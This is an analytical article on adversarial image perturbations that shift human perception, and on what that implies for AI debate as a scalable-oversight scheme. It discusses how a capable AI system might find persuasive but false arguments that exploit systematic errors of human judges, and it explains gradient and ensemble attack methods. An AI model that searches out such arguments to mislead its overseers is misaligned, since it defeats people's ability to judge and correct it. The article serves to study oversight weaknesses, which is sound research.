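# From adversarial images to adversarial arguments: what perceptual transfer to humans implies about judgment

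## The inference from images to arguments

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is anything that sorts inputs into categories. Most of the research concerns neural networks, computer programs that learn to label photographs by adjusting millions of internal numbers until their labels match ones that people supplied. A network can label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still mislabel one that someone has altered so slightly that it looks the same as before. In 2018 and 2023, researchers at Google and several universities reported that some of these alterations also shift what people say they see.

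Several people who work on AI safety think human reasoning probably has weak spots like those in human vision, and that a capable enough AI system could find arguments that exploit them. If they are right, any scheme that asks a person to decide which of two AI-written arguments is correct has a serious problem.

### Perturbations, budgets and transfer

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the basic effect with a photograph of a bear. A network labels the photograph a bear, but labels it a truck after a faint pattern, called a perturbation, is added. A person who glances at both versions sees the same bear in each. The perturbation is so weak that the printed figure shows it amplified.

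An attacker can find the pattern without any insight into bears or trucks. A network takes in a grid of pixel values and puts out a probability for each category. A small increase in one pixel's red value changes every probability slightly. During training, a computer works out which way to nudge each of the network's internal numbers to improve the labels, and this set of directions is the gradient. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the attack applies the same calculation to the picture. The attacker holds the network fixed, computes which way to nudge each pixel value to make "truck" more probable, nudges them all, and repeats. Even a small colour photograph, 224 pixels on a side, has about 150,000 pixel values, so many nudges too small to see can add up to a large change in the answer.

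Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, write the task as a minimisation. For the bear it would read:

$$\min_{X'} \; -\log F(\text{truck} \mid X') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|X' - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $X$ is the original photograph, $X'$ the altered one, and $F$ the probability the network assigns to "truck", so a small value means the network gives the wrong label with confidence. The condition on the right, called the perturbation budget, limits the change to any single pixel value (the L-infinity norm) to $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 255. After each round of changes, the attacker moves any value that exceeds this limit back within it.

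Other studies cap the overall length of the change, called the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under that rule an attacker may change a few pixels a lot. The two kinds of budget use different scales, so comparing their numbers directly can mislead. If an attacker changes every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour image by 2 steps out of 255, the change has an L2 length of about 3 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The typical L2 distance between two unrelated photographs of that size is about 130, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

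All of this requires access to the inside of the network, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. But an adversarial example can also affect a system that was not used to make it, which is called transfer. Elsayed and colleagues recount that an image that fools one network often fools another with a different design or different training data, and sometimes even a decision tree, a far simpler kind of program. An attacker who cannot inspect the real target can therefore work on a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect or query, and hope that the result carries over. This is more likely to succeed with an ensemble attack, which optimises one perturbation against several networks at once. Elsayed and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Yanpei Liu and others that an image that fools five networks is extremely likely to fool a sixth. This raises the question of whether such an image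 might also fool a person.

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example by the intent to cause a mistake. It need not be invisible or make a machine disagree with a human, as people often assume. If either were required, an adversarial example for humans would be a contradiction in terms. They count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label that people gave the clean photograph, assuming that a small perturbation doesn't change the true category. They also note that in text even a one-character change is perceptible, so the change in any verbal counterpart of the bear would be visible.

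### Debate and its judge

The schemes most exposed to such a counterpart are those for scalable oversight. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses this term for the problem of rewarding AI systems correctly when people cannot efficiently judge what the systems do, for instance when human judges cannot follow a model's code just by reading it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as one solution and sets it out as a game. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes both to win. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and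 Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge did not need to think of passports, because each agent had a reason to raise whatever the other left out.

Debate then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, but if it fails, the same training rewards the better liar. They treat the claim as an empirical matter, though they also offer a theorem by analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. If both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only carry out quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that experts believe to be much larger than the set of questions whose answers a quick check can confirm directly. However, the proof assumes a judge who is chosen to suit the problem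 and never makes mistakes in its own checks, and human judges don't meet those conditions.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) discusses belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and suggests remedies such as majority votes and training for judges. On how debate could fail, it warns: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." It also considers an AI system that talks a person into something dangerous through text alone. It considers a single short sentence unlikely to be enough, so it proposes keeping statements short and relying on the opposing agent to expose the attempt.

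### Who has drawn the inference

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, put the idea forward in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a post dated 16 December 2018 on GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. Machine learning systems fail on adversarial examples and on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to behave differently. Even a well-meaning AI system, in trying to work out what people most want, might "in effect be searching for adversarial examples on our value functions". If people asked it for moral or philosophical guidance, it might produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai thought a hostile system could mislead people even more easily, because an attacker only has to check whether the target has been persuaded, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information.

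Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, replied that the analogy was "weaker than it seems". People can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and do not know, which ought to help them detect an adversarial example. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go "horribly wrong" outside familiar surroundings, but did not find it obvious that explicit reasoning would too. Dai answered that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples of its own, "in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong". Shah came to agree on balance, but thought the case less clear for explicit reasoning than for image classifiers, because explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from the ones in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data. This reservation matters for debate,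 which relies on explicit human reasoning rather than intuition, as Shah (2018) notes in *Alignment Newsletter 38*.

Dai granted that people have a safeguard of sorts, because intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. When the two disagree, a person feels confused and may slow down. But both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. Dai guessed that the safeguard works much of the time against human persuaders, with cults and conspiracy theories as the exceptions, but that it would probably fail under much heavier optimisation. When asked whether anyone had tried a similar cross-check in machines, Shah recalled that combining several networks mostly does not help, because adversarial examples transfer between them.

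Another researcher in the thread asked what the analogy added to the fact that people sometimes respond badly to some inputs. Dai replied that human failings had previously seemed something like software bugs, with bad behaviour in rare edge cases. The comparison with adversarial examples suggested instead that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with bad behaviour all around it. Under the first view, a judge might go a whole career without meeting a bug, but under the second, an optimiser would find failures in almost any direction it searched. The exchange doesn't settle which view is right, and neither side cited an experiment on people.

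Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote both the 2018 and the 2023 studies, did have experiments to draw on. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a short talk dated 9 December, began with a personal fear that AI will allow "targeted manipulation of people". Sohl-Dickstein described losing two hours to scrolling on Twitter, where a very simple algorithm rearranges existing posts, and said that against video, audio and text generated live for one particular brain, "I wouldn't stand a chance." Sohl-Dickstein took the bear that becomes a truck as a hint that such precise control of a neural system is possible. The audience then voted on which of two versions of a picture, neither of them a cat, looked more like a cat. One was perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", with a budget of 2 steps out of 255, and by Sohl-Dickstein's estimate about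 50 per cent more hands went up for the "cat" version. In the experiments, the bias at that budget was 2 to 3 per cent. Sohl-Dickstein closed by urging people to worry more about "manipulative superstimuli targeted at us".

That is a broad conclusion to draw from a vote in which no answer was wrong, and Sohl-Dickstein hedged it, saying that strong manipulations transfer "to some degree". In the talk, he named addiction, outrage and buying a particular brand of soda as dangers. He did not claim that a person checking an argument will accept a false one. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had more cautiously kept to pictures, suggesting that someone might alter a photograph of a politician so that voters find the face unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* was less cautious, suggesting on the basis of a later image study that human values might already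 have adversarial examples.

Irving (2025), one of the inventors of debate, gives the version of this inference closest to debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He identifies systematic error as a weak point of debate, and of the argument for its safety that UK AISI had sketched in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Systematic errors are mistakes that judges tend to make in the same direction, so averaging over judges does not remove them. Suppose that judges answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly, and that nobody knows which ones they get wrong. Irving points out that the size of this fraction depends on which questions one counts. Judges may do well on the questions people normally meet, while trained debaters steer them toward strange questions that they mostly get wrong. Similarly, an image classifier can get nearly every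 ordinary photograph right and still fail when an attacker picks the photographs.

Irving's partial remedy lets the opposing debater overrule the judge's answers on a limited share of questions, so a claim wins only if its support would survive errors in any set of answers up to that limit. In the comments, Dai asked how anyone could set the limit for questions with no known right answer. Irving replied that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers to check against. Otherwise, one can raise the limit until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, an option Irving said "isn't amazing".

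### The inference in numbered form

Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Perturbations that researchers compute on artificial networks, without access to any brain, shift what people report seeing.
2. The human mind is a learned system throughout, in the parts that weigh arguments as much as in the parts that recognise a cat.
3. Learned systems have weaknesses of this kind: they do well on inputs like those they learned from and fail on some inputs that an optimiser can construct.
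4. Therefore arguments exist that mislead even careful judges, and a strong enough search can find them.

The argument depends less on the experiments on human vision than their place at the top suggests. Dai reached much the same conclusion without them, and there is also a theoretical case for the claim about learned systems. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough dimensions and it handles ordinary noise imperfectly. People do make mistakes, so some weakness may be inevitable. The experiments show that people and networks also share adversarial examples, which was not inevitable. This matters because an attacker can then use a network in place of a person when searching for such examples.

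The claim that the mind is a learned system *throughout* goes beyond Dai, who described people as machine intelligences made up "at least in part" of modules like those in machine learning. If careful reasoning works differently from the modules that recognise objects, a weakness in vision may be little evidence of a similar weakness in reasoning. Shah's reservation about explicit reasoning concerns this possibility.

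The conclusion claims both that misleading arguments exist and that an attacker could find them. The first claim could be true without the second, because such arguments might be too rare, or too hard to tell apart from failed attempts, for any search to find. An attacker looking for adversarial images can follow the gradient of a surrogate model, but one looking for adversarial arguments would need a model that predicts which arguments a judge will accept. Debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, would normally produce such a model. Because human time is expensive, they suggest training a predictor of the judge's verdicts to decide most debates.

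Sceptics raise three objections to the step from images to arguments. First, perturbed images mislead people only at a glance, whereas a judge can take hours, reread and ask questions. Second, the perturbations act on edges and textures, at a stage of vision that comes before any reasoning, so the results show nothing about how a person weighs evidence. Third, the effects amount to a few percentage points in forced-choice tasks, where people must pick one of the options offered, and a shift that small would rarely change a considered verdict.

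## What perturbations made on ordinary networks did to human observers

The objections about the short glance and the small percentages both depend on how researchers ran the experiments. In 2018 people saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, while in most of the 2023 experiments they could look for as long as they liked. Both studies made their pictures with ordinary image classifiers, which nobody had trained to withstand perturbations. All seven of the 2018 researchers also worked on the 2023 study, so the two studies are not independent checks on each other.

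### Building a perturbation for the human eye

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), the retitled conference version of the paper on transfer to humans, used photographs from ImageNet, which sorts them into 1,000 categories. Many of these categories are too specific for ordinary observers, who may not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever. The researchers therefore merged some of them into six familiar classes, paired as cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" is the sum of its probabilities for all the dog breeds.

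Their attack was targeted, which means that it pushed a picture of a cat toward "dog" in particular and not just away from "cat". To make a perturbation that might also work on a brain, they optimised it against ten networks of six different designs. They combined the ten probabilities into one:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(\text{dog} \mid X) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(\text{dog} \mid X)\Big)$$

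Here $P_k$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to "dog" for the image $X$. The expression is a geometric mean, which the researchers rescaled so that "dog" and "not dog" add up to one. When the networks disagree, it can be much lower than an ordinary average. If there were only two networks, and one gave "dog" 90 per cent while the other gave it 0.1 per cent, the ordinary average would be 45 per cent, but the rescaled geometric mean would be about 9 per cent. An attacker therefore gains little by completely fooling only a few networks, so the search tends toward patterns that work on all of them.

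The search itself repeats one step:

$$X^{n} = \text{clip}\big(X^{n-1} - 2\,\text{sign}(\nabla J),\; X - 32,\; X + 32\big), \qquad J = -\log P_{\text{ens}}(\text{dog} \mid X^{n-1})$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient $\nabla J$, so each round moves every pixel value up or down by 2 steps out of 255, and the clip operation then caps the total change at 32. A pixel needs at least 16 rounds to reach that cap. Moving every pixel by the same amount makes sense when the limit applies to each pixel separately, because a pixel that stays well inside its limit could have been changed further to influence the network.

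The researchers also compressed the photographs' pixel values into the range from 40 to 215 before perturbing them, so that no altered value could go past black or white. They kept pictures perturbed from one class of a pair toward the other only if those pictures fooled all ten networks.

Elsayed and colleagues also accounted for the limits of human eyesight. A network receives every part of a picture equally sharp, while a person sees fine detail only near the point of gaze, so a person would miss a perturbation that relied on fine detail near the edge of the picture. They therefore put a blurring layer in front of each network. From the viewing distance (61 centimetres) and measurements of eyesight in macaque monkeys, they calculated how much detail an observer could resolve at each point of the picture, and the layer blurred away the rest. Because the gradient passes through this layer,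 the attack no longer used its allowed pixel changes on detail that no observer could see.

After comparing versions of a single cat picture by eye, they suspected that the blurring mattered. Veerabadran and colleagues later kept the blurring layer but reported that it was not essential, since they could not detect a reliably strong increase in the effect on people from adding it.

Before showing the pictures to people, Elsayed and colleagues tested them on two networks that had not been used in the attack. Between 57 and 89 per cent of the perturbed pictures fooled these networks, depending on the network and the pair of classes. When they turned each perturbation upside down and added it to the same photograph, no more than 1.5 per cent of the answers changed. The flipped pattern has the same textures and the same amount of change but no longer lines up with the picture, so it is a good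 control for people too.

### What a glance of 63 milliseconds did

Thirty-eight people took part. Each trial began with a cross at the centre of the screen to fix the person's gaze. A picture then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns, called masks, of 20 milliseconds each. Masks leave the brain little time for the slower kinds of visual processing, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. The observer then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers showed the picture so briefly because people with more time hardly ever mistake a cat for a dog, and an experiment can't measure a small rise in errors if people make almost none to begin with.

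The cap of 32 is an eighth of the full brightness range. Elsayed and colleagues chose a size that people could notice on the screen but that would not change the answer of someone with unlimited time. The 2018 result is commonly misdescribed as showing that imperceptible changes fooled people.

People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones or ones with the flipped perturbation. Most of the 38 observers were tested on more than one pair of classes, giving 91 combinations of person and pair. Accuracy was lower on perturbed pictures than on clean ones in 69 of these, and lower than on pictures with the flipped pattern in 61. If the two patterns did equal harm, the second figure would be about 45. Veerabadran and colleagues report the same data as their Experiment 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the extra errors relative to the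 flipped pattern. The flipped control rules out the simplest explanation, that any noise of this strength makes a picture harder to recognise.

It leaves another explanation open. A perturbation that lines up with the picture can blur the features that separate a cat from a dog, such as the outline of the ears. A person who can't make out the ears has to guess, and with only two buttons, every wrong guess about a cat is "dog". The extra errors would then look as if the perturbation had steered people toward "dog" when it had only made the cat harder to recognize.

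To test whether the perturbation did more than damage the picture, Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which both buttons were wrong. An observer in a cat-or-dog session might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog". The cap on the perturbation was slightly larger, at 40, and the researchers also kept pictures that fooled as few as seven of the ten networks. If the perturbation only damaged the picture, observers would have no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat" and would pick the targeted class half the time. They picked it significantly more often in all three pairs, with the largest effect for spider and snake and the smallest for broccoli and cabbage. This is the best evidence in the 2018 study that the perturbation carries some content from the target class.

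In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published, one reviewer objected that the strong assumption of limited time made the contribution "somewhat limited", since people normally see the world without a time limit. That objection was fair, and nothing in the experiment answered it. The reviewer also suspected that cats and dogs simply look alike when shown so briefly. This objection has less force, at least against the condition in which both answer choices were wrong. Similarity between the two classes would make it hard to choose between them, but it would not lead observers to choose the one that the attacker targeted. The researchers also balanced the number of pictures perturbed toward each class.

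Elsayed and colleagues also sorted the trials in which both answer choices were wrong by how long people took to answer. The preference for the targeted class was statistically significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly. The researchers think a perturbation that works well makes people more confident, and confident people answer sooner. If so, a slow answer is a sign that the perturbation had little effect on that trial, not the cause of the weaker effect. People who answered slowly didn't see the picture for longer, because masks replaced it after 63 or 71 milliseconds in every trial, and nobody was told to answer fast or slowly. A result that falls short of significance in a third of the trials also doesn't show that the effect was absent there.

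The effect on response times reversed when one of the buttons was the correct answer, and people tended to take longer over perturbed pictures than over the controls, although only two of the comparisons reached significance. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the real cat in the picture was competing with the hint of dog in the perturbation.

### Taking away the time limit

In 2018 the researchers thought that the effect depended on brief viewing. In the slides of a talk that September, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), they concluded that the transfer "mostly vanishes upon long time presentation." They supported this with responses to one picture, a spider perturbed toward "snake". Of six people who saw it briefly, 67 per cent called it a snake. None of the 13 people who could study it at length, in an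 email survey after the experiment, did so.

That is weak evidence for a general claim. Even if one person in five still called the spider a snake after a long look, a sample of 13 would include no such person about one time in eighteen. A single picture that worked unusually well at a glance also can't represent the rest.

Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog task with about 50 people from an online platform and no time limit. People got 13.5 per cent of the perturbed pictures wrong, against 8.9 per cent of the control pictures. This gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range measured for the short glance, so with a cap of 32 the extra errors persist when people take their time. Veerabadran and colleagues took this as a sign that some of the effect in Experiment 1 may come from the perturbation covering parts of the picture, because a covered ear stays covered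 however long people look. The result therefore doesn't show that the perturbation steers people toward the target.

In *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, Harding, Rajivan and colleagues also objected that the evidence for transfer came from a single task with exposures of around 70 milliseconds. They showed people handwritten digits with no time limit, in two experiments with 300 people each. In the first, the attack changed a limited set of pixels to make a network classify a 3 as an 8, for example. People named 94.2 per cent of these digits correctly, against 96.8 per cent of clean ones. In the second, the attack changed almost every pixel without targeting a particular digit, and accuracy fell from 97.8 per cent on clean digits to 82.7 per cent on altered ones.

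The larger drop came with enormous perturbations. The average total change was 296 on a picture of 784 pixels, where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. That averages more than a third of the full range per pixel, about three times the cap that Elsayed and colleagues used. Harding and colleagues had no flipped control, so their accuracy figures can't distinguish digits that the noise made hard to read from digits that it made look like other digits.

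Participants also rated how similar two pictures were on a scale from 0 to 10, and these ratings were more useful than the naming results. For the targeted attack, the size of the perturbation did not significantly predict whether people named the digit correctly, but the similarity ratings fell steadily as the perturbation grew. People registered changes that did not affect the names they gave, which an experiment that only counts wrong names would miss. More generally, Lepori and Firestone (2022) recommend "sensitive tests" for comparing human and machine perception.

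### Two versions of the same omelette

When perturbations are small and people have plenty of time, they answer according to what the photograph shows, and the perturbation has no visible effect on their answers. In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed participants two versions of one photograph side by side, perturbed in different ways, and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen, without masks, until the participant answered. If the photograph showed an omelette, both versions showed the same omelette, so seeing it clearly didn't help participants choose between them.

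The perturbations were much smaller than in 2018, with caps of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. The researchers made them on six networks. Participants worked at home on their own screens, so the team could not rely on a fixed viewing distance. At each iteration of the attack, the researchers rotated the picture by a random angle of up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its size and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width, which favoured perturbations that survived such changes.

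The three experiments of this kind had 389, 396 and 389 participants. Each person answered 104 questions. Eight of these, such as a choice between clean images of a dog and a cat, had obvious answers, and the task ended early for anyone who failed too many of them.

In Experiment 2 the photograph did show the target. Participants saw two versions of a cat photograph, one perturbed toward "cat" and one away from it, and chose the more cat-like. But the perturbation might simply sharpen one picture and blur the other, and a sharper cat might well look more like a cat even to someone whose vision has nothing in common with a neural network's.

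In Experiment 3 the photograph showed something else. One version carried a perturbation toward "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation mirrored left to right. The two patterns have the same strength and texture, so those properties can't explain a preference. The mirrored pattern is a stricter control than the upside-down one from 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. However, a pattern that lines up with the picture might still be easier to see than one that doesn't, and participants might just pick the picture that looks more tampered with. In a separate experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that the pictures perturbed toward the target did look more distorted, but the distortion did not account for people's choices.

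Experiment 4 closes that loophole. One version carried a perturbation toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants were asked in some blocks of trials which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always chose the more distorted picture, or the sharper one, would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, and so average 50 per cent. Only a person whose choice changes with the question can score above that. The question is close to nonsense, since neither omelette looks like a truck. Participants probably understood it in different ways, as Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge, but it is hard to see how that could favour the answer the networks predict.

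In all three experiments, people were more likely than chance to choose the version the networks predicted. Averaged over the four caps, they chose it about 3 to 5 percentage points above the 50% chance rate in Experiment 2, and 5 to 7 points above it in Experiments 3 and 4. The preference grew with the cap but was reliable even at the smallest cap, 2, and it appeared for each of the four target classes or pairs of classes in every experiment. It disappeared when the data were shuffled, as a real effect should, and it did not seem to come from a handful of odd pictures. When participants had to name single perturbed pictures, they made few errors even at a cap of 16, so the perturbations generally did not change what people thought the pictures showed.

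These experiments address a reviewer's 2018 objection to the time limit. A short glance can reveal the effect but isn't necessary for it. The early belief that the effect vanishes with more time came from an experiment in which each image had a correct answer that people could find if they looked longer.

People do not seem to know that the perturbations influence their choices. In a summary of the study for general readers, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. People also often fail to see the perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to identify perturbed images and found that they almost always missed the weakest perturbations but sometimes detected stronger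 ones. Even someone who notices faint speckle on an omelette may not know that it pushes their judgment toward "cat".

The networks predicted the direction of the effect much better than its strength on particular pictures. For each picture, Veerabadran and colleagues compared how strongly people favored the target with how strongly a network not used in the attack did. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments, where 1 would mean that the network and people ranked the pictures identically. An attacker could not use a network like this one to identify, with much confidence, the few pictures that sway people most.

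### How much is 52 per cent?

People most often quote the smallest effect. In Experiment 4, with perturbations capped at 2, participants chose the version that the perturbation favoured on 52 per cent of trials. A network not used to create the perturbations did so on 85.3 per cent of trials when given the same kind of choice.

A simple model makes the comparison easier to grasp. Suppose that the perturbation decides a share $q$ of all choices outright, and that the rest are coin flips. The targeted version then wins with probability

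$$P = q + \frac{1-q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 2P - 1.$$

The 52 per cent figure for people gives a $q$ of 4 per cent, and the network's 85.3 per cent gives a $q$ of about 71 per cent. The model is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether perturbations decide a few choices completely or influence all of them slightly.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that inattention explains some of the difference, because a participant who isn't looking will be right half the time by chance. It can't explain much, though. Even if participants had ignored the pictures on half of all trials, the rate on the other half would have been only 54 per cent, and the questions with obvious answers make that much inattention unlikely.

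The effect is far too small to see in any one person. If the four caps were spread evenly over the 96 ordinary trials, each participant made 24 choices at a cap of 2. Guessing would produce 12 choices of the targeted version on average, and a rate of 52 per cent would produce about 12.5. Chance alone commonly shifts that count by two or three. The result is reliable only because nearly 400 people took part and together made more than 9,000 choices at that cap.

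A second model, called a probit model, shows what such a push might do when there is real evidence to go on. In this model, a person weighs the evidence for one answer against the other, random noise that follows a bell curve disturbs the result, and the person picks whichever answer comes out ahead. The push is measured in standard deviations, the typical size of the noise. With no real evidence either way, a constant push of 0.05 standard deviations raises a rate of 50 per cent to 52. Reaching the network's 85.3 per cent takes a push of about 1.05 standard deviations.

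Now suppose that there is real evidence for the right answer and that the perturbation pushes against it with the same force as before. The share of wrong answers is then:

| Real evidence for the right answer (standard deviations) | Errors with no push | Errors with the human-sized push (0.05) | Errors with the network-sized push (1.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 32.6% | 70.9% |
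| 1 | 15.9% | 17.1% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.16% | 2.6% |

When the evidence for the correct answer is 2 standard deviations strong, a person is wrong 2.3 per cent of the time without the perturbation and about 2.6 per cent of the time with it, which is three extra mistakes in a thousand decisions. The same perturbation produced 20 extra choices in a thousand when people had nothing else to go on. Experiments 2 to 4 measure the effect where it is largest, because the pair of pictures gives people no other grounds for choosing. This makes the experiments sensitive enough to detect the effect, but it also means that 52 per cent is not the rate at which a perturbed photograph fools people in ordinary life.

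The table assumes that the push stays the same size as the evidence gets stronger, which no experiment has tested directly. The untimed cat-and-dog task offers a rough comparison because it had a right answer. In the same model, its rise in errors from 8.9 to 13.5 per cent corresponds to a push of about 0.24 standard deviations. That is five times as strong as the push in Experiment 4, with a perturbation cap 16 times as large. Some of it may come from features being hidden rather than from steering.

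Veerabadran and colleagues note, however, that an effect can be weak on any one person and still reliable across a population. Suppose 1,001 people have no other evidence, choose independently of one another and each have a 52 per cent chance of following the perturbation. On average about 521 of them follow it, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a majority follows it about 90 per cent of the time. With 101 people the figure is about 66 per cent, and with 10,001 a majority is practically certain. Adding people cancels their random errors but not the bias they share, and the systematic errors that worry Irving in debate behave the same way.

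By the same arithmetic, a majority is likely to go wrong only if the push outweighs the real evidence. For a push of 0.05 standard deviations, that means people would have split 52 to 48 or closer without it. If 60 per cent would otherwise have answered correctly, the perturbation would lower that to about 58 per cent, and the majority in a group of 1,001 would still be right almost every time. But the figure of 0.05 comes from perturbations made on ordinary networks with a cap of 2. Perturbations made on robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples, push people much harder.

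## What perturbations made on robust networks did

An attack exploits the sensitivities of the network used to make it, and an ordinary network is sensitive to many patterns that people barely notice. Training the network on attacks against itself can remove much of that sensitivity. Perturbations that still fool the network after this training affect people far more than perturbations made on an ordinary network.

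### Adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training photograph, $y$ its label and $\theta$ the network's internal numbers. $L$ is a penalty that grows as the network $f_\theta$ gives less probability to the right label. The inner part plays the attacker and finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the penalty most. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average penalty.

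In practice, a computer alternates between attacking the network and training it. It takes a batch of labelled photographs and alters each one over several rounds to fool the current network. It then adjusts the network's numbers slightly toward giving the altered pictures their original labels. It attacks the next batch using the adjusted network, so each attack targets the remaining weaknesses. With ten rounds of attack, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

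A network trained this way can still be fooled. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four strong robust networks. The best of them labelled 79.7 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 62.3 per cent after an attack capped at 4 steps out of 255. Larger perturbations do more damage.

The training procedure may also explain why attacks on robust networks look meaningful to people. An ordinary network uses any pattern that helps it predict labels, including faint textures that a small perturbation can add or erase. During adversarial training, the attacker keeps changing those textures while the label stays the same, so the network learns to give them little weight and to rely on features that are hard to fake with a small perturbation, such as the outline of a muzzle. An attacker who wants to push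 the trained network toward "dog" then has to add something like a muzzle, which people also recognise. If this account is right, a perturbation made on a robust network should sway people more than an equally large one made on an ordinary network.

### Nine categories at a budget of 30

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared four versions of a single network design, one ordinary and three trained to be robust with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They used each version to perturb photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Some perturbations only pushed the network away from the right category, and others pushed it toward a chosen one.

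The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask before or after it. Nine buttons then appeared in random positions, and people had unlimited time to press one. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle, and the researchers used mistakes on those to correct the results for inattention.

The main results come from perturbations with an L2 length of up to 30. Spread evenly over the picture, that is a change of about 20 steps out of 255 in every pixel value. The 2018 experiments capped the change in each pixel value at 32 steps, which would allow a length of up to about 49 on a picture of this size. The researchers chose 30 because random noise of that length hardly affects people. According to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misidentified 13.4 per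 cent of photographs with such noise and 11.6 per cent of clean ones.

When the perturbation came from the network trained with a budget of 3, people chose a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time, but random guessing would do the same 89 per cent of the time. The targeted perturbations are better evidence, because people chose the category the researchers had picked in advance about 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for random guessing. Using the same budget to blend in a real photograph from the target category had no measurable effect.

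Perturbations from the ordinary network had no targeted effect either, and they barely disrupted people's answers. This is compatible with the small effects Veerabadran and colleagues found, because they attacked six networks at once instead of one and asked a question that people could not answer from the photograph.

The targeted effect also appeared with other starting pictures. It was 55 per cent for snapshots and images collected from the internet, and 70 per cent when the attack started from random noise. The noise result needs some caution because the pictures for some categories were unconvincing. People had to press one of nine buttons, with no "none of these" option, so some may have picked the nearest match to a picture that didn't really look like anything.

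This experiment undercuts the objection that the effects on people are tiny. With the same photographs, budget and task, changing only the network that produced the perturbations raised the effect from almost nothing to 60 per cent. How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on how well the network that produced it matches them. The 2023 figure of 52 per cent reflects the ordinary networks used to make the perturbations as well as the people who looked at them.

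The size of the perturbation still matters. Even with the best network, people chose the target more than 10 per cent of the time only when the perturbation reached a length of about 9, three times the length that a cap of 2 allows. More robust training doesn't always help either. The network trained with a budget of 3 matched people better than the one trained with a budget of 1, but perturbations made on the network trained with a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given size.

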